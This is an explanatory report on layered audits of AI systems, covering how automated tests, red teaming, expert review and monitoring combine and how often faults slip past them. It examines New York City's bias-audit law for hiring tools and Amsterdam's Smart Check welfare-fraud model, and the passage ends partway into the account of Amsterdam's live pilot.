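# Layered audits of AI systems: automated testing, expert review and monitoring

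## What a layered audit is and how its layers connect

An audit of an AI system examines the system, or the organisation that develops it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own published principles. A layered audit combines several kinds of check, called layers: automated tests, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, review by specialists, and monitoring after release. Each layer has known weaknesses, and people combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How often that happens depends on which faults each layer tends to miss and on how the results of one layer reach the next.

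Adding layers to an audit does not make up for unsettled criteria. In an American dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the case to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts when nobody has settled the criterion.

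### The four layers

An automated test is a check that software runs and scores without a person judging each output. Some tests compare outputs with known answers. Others use an automated grader, a language model that scores another system's outputs (papers often call it an LLM judge). Automated tests are easy to repeat, so a developer can run thousands of them after every change. But they cover only what somebody thought to test, and a test of the model alone can miss faults in the product around it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of audits that look beyond the model, gives the example of a data connection that garbles patients' records on their way to a diagnostic model. The hospital would get wrong answers even if the model passed every test.

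In red teaming, people or software try to make a system fail. It is useful for finding rare, severe failures that an ordinary test set would probably not contain. Because red teamers choose inputs to provoke a failure, they can show that the failure is possible but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

Domain experts are specialists in the field where the system is used, such as physicians or fraud investigators. They can judge outputs that have no answer key, and they can help set the audit's criteria. Their time is scarce, and review can take a lot of it. Davis and colleagues quote one account of auditing radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist sit together for hours and read every case the AI got wrong. Expert review in an audit differs from having a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or can change a system's output before it takes effect.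 That person is part of how the system operates, and an audit may need to examine how well the arrangement works.

Monitoring means continuing to check a system after its release. Its main purpose is to detect drift, a change over time in the system, its users or its inputs that makes earlier test results unreliable. Vadlamani and colleagues treat monitoring as a statistical problem in which auditors set a limit, such as on the error rate or the gap between two groups, and keep estimating, with a stated uncertainty, whether the system has crossed it. This is hard to estimate because auditors may not learn for years, if ever, whether some predictions were correct.

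### Internal and third-party auditors

Internal auditors work for the organisation whose system they examine, while third-party auditors are independent of both the system's developer and its user. Choosing a third-party auditor mostly means giving up access to gain independence. Internal auditors can see training data, unfinished versions of a model and the engineers' reasons for their choices, and they can intervene before launch. Third-party auditors can often only send inputs to the released system and read its outputs.

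An auditor's access therefore determines which layers they can run. Someone who can only query a system can test it automatically and red-team it, but cannot inspect its training data or follow its live records. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the usual pattern: full access for internal teams, partial access for trusted third parties, partial or full access for regulators, and outside queries only for academics and civil society groups. No single group sees everything. Users and outside researchers sometimes encounter behaviour that never appeared in the developer's controlled tests. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier AI developers are one attempt to grade how much confidence an audit can support.

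Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, argue that without outside accountability, managers may ignore audit findings that threaten the business, and that competition makes this worse. They want external auditors to work with the developer, because the developer holds most of the knowledge and equipment. They concede that people can reasonably doubt how independent such an auditor would be.

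### Where the approach came from

Many elements of a layered audit existed by 2020. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them then at Google, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside product development and borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance. It has five stages. In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it may affect, and independent domain experts and members of marginalised groups take part in an ethical review. In mapping, the auditors interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", which lists the ways the design could fail. In the third stage, they collect documents on the data and the model. In testing, they attack the system at the likely weak points on the list and update the list with the results. In reflection, they compare the findings with the company's declared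 principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

Two invented clients illustrate the method, one wanting a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and the other a tool for screening reports of child abuse. Even the photo booth excludes some people, including autistic customers whose expressions the detector misreads. The audit of the screening tool might end in cancelling the project. The auditors rate each risk by severity and likelihood, but their estimate of likelihood looks weak because they base it on how often the failure occurs under adversarial testing, which is not a sample of ordinary use. Raji and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

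The idea of continuous monitoring came from accounting, where researchers had discussed continuous auditing since 1989. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied it to AI in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*. They define it as a near-real-time electronic support system for auditors that automatically and continuously checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards. Software does the repetitive checking and reports exceptions, so human auditors can spend their time on interpretation. When they scored existing audit tools and frameworks on six criteria, such as whether the checks run automatically and repeat regularly, only about one in five did well. The framework of Raji and colleagues fell in the lowest group. Minkkinen and colleagues also warn that if opaque software is the problem, automated auditing may add more of it, and someone would then have to audit the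 auditing software. They suggest keeping that software simple and transparent, and perhaps certifying it.

Mökander and colleagues introduced the word "layer" a year later, but they used it for three objects of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops a language model, including its procedures, incentives and allocation of responsibility. A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues while the product is in use. It is clearer to call these objects levels and keep "layer" for a kind of check, because the two can vary independently. A model audit may use both automated tests and red teaming. An audit could also cover all three levels with only one kind of check, such as document review, but it would then have no way to catch what the documents leave out.

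The principle that carries over from their scheme is that audits work only when each one's results inform the others. A model audit documents the model's limitations, which the builders and auditors of an application need to know. Monitoring an application depends on the developer having a monitoring plan, which a governance audit should verify. The developer should then use what it learns from the application's failures to change how it builds the next model.

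### Four links between layers

Different kinds of check also need to exchange information. For example, a benefits office might use a language model to draft replies to claimants. An automated grader scores every draft, experienced caseworkers review some of them, and the office tracks complaints and corrections. Four links between these checks make them one audit.

Sampling determines which drafts the caseworkers read. If they read only the drafts the grader flagged, they learn how many of the flags are wrong but nothing about the faults the grader missed. To learn about those, they have to read a random sample of the drafts that passed. An office can reasonably read a larger share of the high-stakes letters, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates an overall rate.

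An escalation rule sends a case to someone with more expertise or authority, for example when the grader is uncertain, two graders disagree, or the letter tells a claimant that payments will stop. The rule is of little use unless that person can act. Only 6.9% of the publications that Davis and colleagues reviewed assessed whether anyone had clear authority to make and uphold such decisions.

Calibration means bringing graders, human or automated, to a common standard by comparing their labels. The caseworkers and the automated grader score the same drafts, and the office looks at where their scores differ. Sometimes the automated grader is too lenient. If two caseworkers disagree with each other, the written standard needs revising before anyone adjusts the software. The office can also use these drafts to estimate the automated grader's error rate, if there are enough of them.

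Triggers are preset conditions that start a new review. They might include an update to the model, a change in benefit rules, an error rate above the agreed limit or a cluster of similar complaints. Some offices would also want adaptive monitoring, whose intensity rises or falls with what it finds. Without triggers, monitoring can record a decline, but nobody has to act on it. Acting is difficult even with triggers because, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, a live system needs quick corrections, which rules out retraining the whole model.

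### What the wiring does to the miss rate

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these links. A check's sensitivity is the share of faults it flags, and its specificity is the share of faultless outputs it leaves unflagged. Suppose the automated tests miss 20% of faults and the experts miss 30%, so their sensitivities are 80% and 70%.

In the most favourable design, both layers examine every output and either can flag a fault on its own. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%, of faults.

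The independence assumption is doubtful because a fault the tests missed will often be harder for an expert to spot than other faults. A fluent and plausible wrong answer can fool both a grader and a tired reader, and if both layers work from the same list of risks, both will miss a risk that isn't on it. Suppose the tests miss 20 of 100 faults, and the experts miss 80% of those 20. Then 16 faults escape both layers. If the experts also miss 14 of the other 80 faults, their overall miss rate is still 30%. Measuring the two layers separately would therefore give the same miss rates as before, but the experts now reduce the escapes from 20 to 16, rather than to the 6 expected under independence.

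In another common design, experts review only what the tests flag, and a fault counts only if the experts confirm it. Both layers must therefore catch the fault. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 of faults. The other 44% escape, which is more than either layer would miss alone.

| Out of 100 faults | Misses are independent | Experts miss 80% of what the tests missed |
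|---|---|---|
| Both layers catch | 56 | 66 |
| Only the tests catch | 24 | 14 |
| Only the experts catch | 14 | 4 |
| Neither catches | 6 | 16 |
| Escape if either layer can raise a fault | 6 | 16 |
| Escape if experts must confirm each flag | 44 | 34 |

The last two rows move in opposite directions because shared blind spots hurt the first design and slightly help the second, in which experts must confirm each fault. The second design lets through every fault that at least one layer misses, which is 20 plus 30 minus the faults that both miss. The first design still always lets through fewer faults. The layers cannot both miss more than 20 faults in 100, so the first design lets through at most 20 and the second at least 30.

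Suppose a third reviewer is added who misses only 10% of faults, independently of the other two. If any one reviewer can raise a fault, the share of faults that escape falls from 6% to 0.6%. If all three must agree, it rises from 44% to about 50%. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to the strength of an audit.

Requiring experts to confirm flags can reduce both their workload and the number of false alarms, though the audit then misses more faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and each layer also wrongly flags 10% of the faultless ones, independently. In the first design, the experts read all 1,000 outputs, and the audit finds 47 of the faults and raises about 180 false alarms. In the confirming design, they read 135 outputs, and the audit finds 28 faults and raises about 10 false alarms. An organisation that pays physicians by the hour, or that must investigate everyone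 it flags, may well choose the confirming design.

A compromise is to have the experts read everything flagged plus a random tenth of the rest, about 87 more outputs. The tests missed 10 faults, so the extra reading will contain about one of them, and there is close to an even chance that the experts find none. A sample this small catches few faults, but results from many batches show roughly how many the tests miss. This estimate runs low because experts overlook faults too.

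The confirming design can also arise without anyone choosing it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that large audits of deployed systems need software to filter the records first, and that the filter adds errors. Later layers will not examine any records the filter wrongly discards.

### How little testing the frameworks have had

Real miss rates would have to come from trials, and the frameworks have had few. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treat the integration of a system's parts, surroundings and neighbouring systems as central to an audit. Of these, 65.5% propose an approach rather than apply an existing one. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and nearly 75% use internal auditing. Domain experts take part in 44.8%. About two-thirds share the auditing among several roles, often without making clear who leads or who is accountable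 for the result. The review was published in August 2026, but its searches ended in November 2024, so it does not cover later work.

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks, including the one by Raji and colleagues. They found that the frameworks centred on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring needed for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Their own proposal reached the "posture-ready" level on the benchmark used for the comparison, but they had designed that benchmark themselves.

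In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype assurance framework for outside assessors. It includes interview questions for everyone from executives to end-users, a four-grade scale for each stage of a system's life, and a template for the final report. They call it assurance because they reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment, and want to examine the development process as well. They cite an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lack even suggestive evidence that they work.

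Two members of the team tried the prototype on a private firm's decommissioned document-tagging tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed eleven people involved with the two systems, and the interviews turned up real problems. A designer of the tagging tool said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing tool could not get concrete information on its effects. Six experts in auditing and governance then heard a ten-minute presentation and gave mostly favourable opinions, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

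This is evidence that the interviews are workable and produce useful information. It is hardly evidence about combined layers, because the team collected no outcome data (training data, performance records or documentation), so half of what the prototype is meant to grade went untested. Kim and colleagues call their results exploratory. They say a proper test would be a randomised study over several years that compares their method with other approaches or with an organisation's usual practice, and they leave this for later work.

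## New York City's hiring-tool audits: a law that requires one statistical test

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 requires only an annual statistical comparison of how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. Researchers and a state auditor have since examined the test results and how many employers run the test.

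### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, lists the three situations that count: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% would fall outside the law, as long as the score never overrules anyone. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that when two employers use identical software, one may need an audit while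 the other does not.

A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

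### The impact ratio

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out how auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group. The auditor finds the group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 36 of 180 Asian applicants (20%). The impact ratio for the Asian applicants is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, like this one, as evidence of adverse impact, though the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 doesn't set this or any other threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although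 other discrimination laws still apply.

Even with groups of this size, the ratio is imprecise. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about one time in forty, so the tool probably favours the white applicants. But a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.46 to 0.96, so the tool's long-run ratio could be above or below 0.8.

The test is much less reliable for small groups. Suppose 20 Native American applicants also apply. Their ratio is 0.67 if the tool advances four of them and 0.83 if it advances five, so one person determines whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. If the rate for white applicants is fixed at 30%, a tool that gives Native American applicants the same chance would still advance four or fewer of the 20, and so fall below 0.8, about 24% of the time. A tool that gave them only a 20% chance would get above 0.8 about 37% of the time.

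A small group can also distort the other groups' ratios, because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate. If the tool happens to advance eight of the 20 applicants in the small group, their rate is 40%, and the ratio for the 200 white applicants drops to 0.75.

The city's rules deal with this by letting auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The fix is crude because a selection rate's precision depends mainly on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the total. In the example, the 20 Native American applicants are 5% of the data, so the auditor must report their nearly meaningless ratio. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 900, which is large enough for a fairly good estimate. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

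### What the test leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure validity, which is whether a tool's scores predict how well people do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in any large sample but would be useless for hiring. The ratio also can't show whether a tool wrongly rejects qualified people from one group more often than from another. Testing for that requires an error-based fairness measure, which needs some record of who was qualified.

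The law doesn't require a recruiter, an occupational psychologist or anyone else who knows the job to look at the tool. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may do more than the minimum, but an employer looking for the cheapest audit has no reason to pay for the extra work.

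The law also doesn't require monitoring between audits. If the model or the mix of applicants changes a month after the audit, the employer can keep using the tool for another eleven months before anyone has to recalculate the ratios. The EU's AI Act sets broader requirements for hiring systems.

Some of the omissions are in the statistic itself. Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If a company interviews only the top 5%, equal shares of two groups could score above the median while very different shares get interviews.

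*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that an employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the ratios in those audits provide no information about the tool.

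### How many employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues measured compliance about four months after the law took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and assigned them 391 employers, drawn at random from a list. Most companies on the list had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for an audit report and a notice to candidates. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

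Eighteen employers (5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3%) had posted notices. Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

The students found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but this doesn't show that those employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have run an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

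The audits that employers did post looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect, with some evidence, that employers publish favourable results and withhold the rest. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case against the employer, which might cost far more than the city's fines.

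Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result and the earlier study's are closer than they look, because the nine low ratios in the earlier study could have affected more than half of its 13 distinct reports. An audit that reports many small groups will also often contain a low ratio by chance.

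Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assuming all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the example above, 60 more people might have applied without stating their race. If all of them were Asian and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Asian applicants would be 36 / 240, or 15%, and the ratio to the white rate would be 0.50. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 96 / 240, or 40%, and the ratio would be 1.33. Across the real audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

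Employers also seem inconsistent about repeating the audit each year. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these successors appeared to reuse data from the same period, so the new audit provided no new evidence.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated one of the department's compliance checks. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but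 other accounts of the review agree with theirs.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). It told the Comptroller it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But 75% of the test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants often can't tell that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it. Two complaints in two years are therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

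The department reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had an enforcement workbook and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when judging potential violations. This is some evidence that a second, more careful review catches more problems. The department's miss rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations, and the department declined to fully investigate all of them.

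Both reviews also excluded the most serious failures, those of employers that should have run an audit and didn't. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union.

### What the city changed in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This refusal matters because the law depends on employers to identify themselves.

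Since then the department has had a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Appoints Pro-Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025) reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani promised to double the department's funding. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert for companies from the law firm WilmerHale. The department could use these resources for the searches it had declined to make. In August, though, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still said that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations.

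New legislation has so far not changed the test. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a one-off study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees and does not amend Local Law 144. A bill from May would create an office to handle complaints about AI.

### The case for a narrow test

A defender of the law could say that a narrow test, unlike a broad audit, is cheap, comparable between employers and easy to enforce. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, made a related argument about regulation in general, telling the City Council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that rules should be narrow and rest on clear, objective, public standards. The impact ratio fits that description better than an expert's opinion of a hiring tool would.

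The claim about cost is the most convincing. The calculation needs only counts of applicants by group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate it at their auditing firm, as they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), though they regard the required tests as a minimum. But some of the work has shifted to the public. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and transcribing them.

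Impact ratios from different audits are mostly not comparable. The official definition doesn't allow a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The pooled data, the test data and the unknown applicants also make comparison harder, so a ratio of 0.85 at one company may not mean the same as 0.85 at another.

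The department appears to have done a poor job of checking whether posted audits contain the required numbers, even though this is easy to check. It is harder to determine whether an employer that posted no audit was required to post one. To settle this, Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by their purpose, so that the law applies to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the score. They would also have employers file their audits in one public place. The law could adopt both changes and still require only a narrow statistical test.

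The law may still have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, and they think the most likely benefit is that employers have to measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. The test also turned up many low ratios, but the law doesn't require anyone to investigate or fix the tools that produced them. Expert review of those tools would be a sensible second layer, and it would cost much less than reviewing every tool. However, it would not reach employers that never post an audit, and it would give the others one more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

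## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: many reviews, then a live trial

Amsterdam gave its welfare model, Smart Check, most of the checks that New York's law leaves out. The city began designing the model in 2019 to select which new welfare applications its investigators should examine. City staff tested it for bias, asked outside organisations and benefit recipients to review it, had investigators recheck its selections, and then tried it on live applications. The model did badly in that trial, and the city abandoned it in November 2023.

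The most detailed evidence comes from journalists. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and had the city run tests on the real data. It published its technical analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It also worked with MIT Technology Review and a Dutch newspaper on an account of the people involved, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

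### How Smart Check worked

Under the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening and send fewer people to investigation, with a larger share of those investigations finding real problems. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since recipients have to repay any benefits they weren't entitled to. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

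Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56 for investigation.

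The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Any prejudice in the investigators' judgements could pass into the model, and the city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. The training cases were also unusual because more than half of them carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

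After the model flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department decided on the benefits, according to the entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily. Staff could correct a wrong flag, but often only after the applicant had gone through some of the process that the city was trying to spare them.

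### The reviews before the live trial

Amsterdam's audit had five layers, in this order: bias tests, outside technical review, advice from a council representing welfare clients, a pre-pilot without consequences for applicants, and a live pilot. In practice the layers overlapped, and the bias tests ran throughout.

The city's own analysts ran the bias tests, comparing the model's mistakes across groups such as men and women or Dutch and non-Dutch citizens. They could change the model themselves, and they had a strong reason to correct any bias they found, because the team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't.

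The outside reviewers included the consulting firm Deloitte, whose contract cost €35,000. The city also consulted its data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, and all three approved the project. They could advise on the design and its safeguards, but there were no results from live use yet. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university AI lab that the city says it consulted, warns that if models are trained on old investigations, "we will end up [with] historic biases".

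In March 2022 the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare policy, recommended stopping the whole project. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and city staff had presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. The council argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate, and that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory.

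The council influenced the project's details but could not stop it from going ahead. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site hosted by the city, the council's advice led to the removal of potentially discriminatory variables, including age. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". But the council's argument about proportionality didn't depend on emotion or on the model's accuracy, and a better bias test could not have answered it.

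For the pre-pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

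The analysts then measured the caseworkers in the same way, which is unusual. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. This gave the city a realistic baseline, and the first model was worse than the caseworkers overall.

### One model, four measures of fairness

New York's impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Amsterdam also knew something about whether the model had selected the right people, so it could use error-based fairness measures, which compare a model's mistakes across groups. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model:

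| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (equal rates are called statistical parity) | flagged ÷ everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ those who did not warrant investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

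It is easier to see what happened with numbers of people. These percentages imply the following results for 1,000 applicants from each group, with some rounding:

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation, and the model flagged them | 353 | 209 |
| Warranted investigation, but the model missed them | 244 | 261 |
| Did not warrant investigation, but the model flagged them | 177 | 137 |
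| Did not warrant investigation, and the model left them alone | 226 | 393 |

Both non-Dutch and Dutch applicants had reason to complain about the model. Among people with nothing wrong in their applications, it flagged 177 of 403 non-Dutch applicants (44%) and 137 of 530 Dutch applicants (26%). But a flag was weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant, even though it led to the same investigation. Of the 346 Dutch people flagged, 137 (40%) had done nothing to warrant it, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch people flagged. The dispute over the COMPAS tool in American courts had much the same form.

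The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that warranted investigation. In these figures it is about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The false positive share ties the other measures together, because there are two ways to calculate it:

- false positive share = flag rate × false discovery rate
- false positive share = share who did not warrant investigation × false positive rate

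For the non-Dutch group, 53.04% × 33.33% and 40.3% × 43.88% both come to about 17.7%.

Suppose the designers give both groups a false positive rate of 30%. By the second formula, the model then wrongly flags 0.403 × 0.30 = 12.1% of non-Dutch applicants and 0.530 × 0.30 = 15.9% of Dutch ones. If it also flags 40% of each group, the false discovery rate is 30% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch ones. To make both rates 35%, the designers would have to flag 35% of non-Dutch applicants and 45% of Dutch ones, even though a larger share of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. No setting equalises all three measures unless the base rates are the same or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

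A poor model can improve on several measures of bias at once. The mathematics only rules out full equality on all of them, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that less bias on one definition always means more on another.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it protects groups better than individuals. Even if the city had met its standard exactly, with a false positive share of 15% in both groups, the model would still have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 28% of the Dutch ones.

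The base rates are doubtful because they depend on the judgement of city staff. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the difference between 60% and 47% reflects their prejudice, and some of the model's flags counted as correct were wrong. All four measures use the investigators' conclusions as the ground truth, so none can detect such errors.

### Reweighting the training data

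The analysts tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model is trained. Among cases that had turned out to be worth investigating, they gave less weight to those involving people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to those involving people with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had turned out not to be worth investigating.

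In a simple version of the method, the training data might contain 100 people from each group, with 60 investigation-worthy cases in the non-Western group and 40 in the Western group. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the 40 gets 50/40, or 1.25. For the remaining cases the weights are reversed, with 1.25 for the non-Western group and 0.83 for the Western group. Both groups now count as 50% investigation-worthy, so a feature such as the number of addresses is less useful to the model as a stand-in for a migration background. The method changes how much each file counts but doesn't correct the old judgements in them.

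The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, making the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In the team's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people who did not warrant investigation, and that gap grew too. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children.

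Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials about this kind of problem before the pilot. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants as a whole while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postal codes. There are too many such combinations for any bias test to cover, and the smaller groups would have too few applicants for a reliable estimate. His letter did not stop the pilot. Members of the elected city council, who might have questioned it, learned about Smart Check only in the month when officials planned to start the pilot.

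### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran Smart Check on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and its flags now had consequences. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, but two of the city's own accounts say it started in April.

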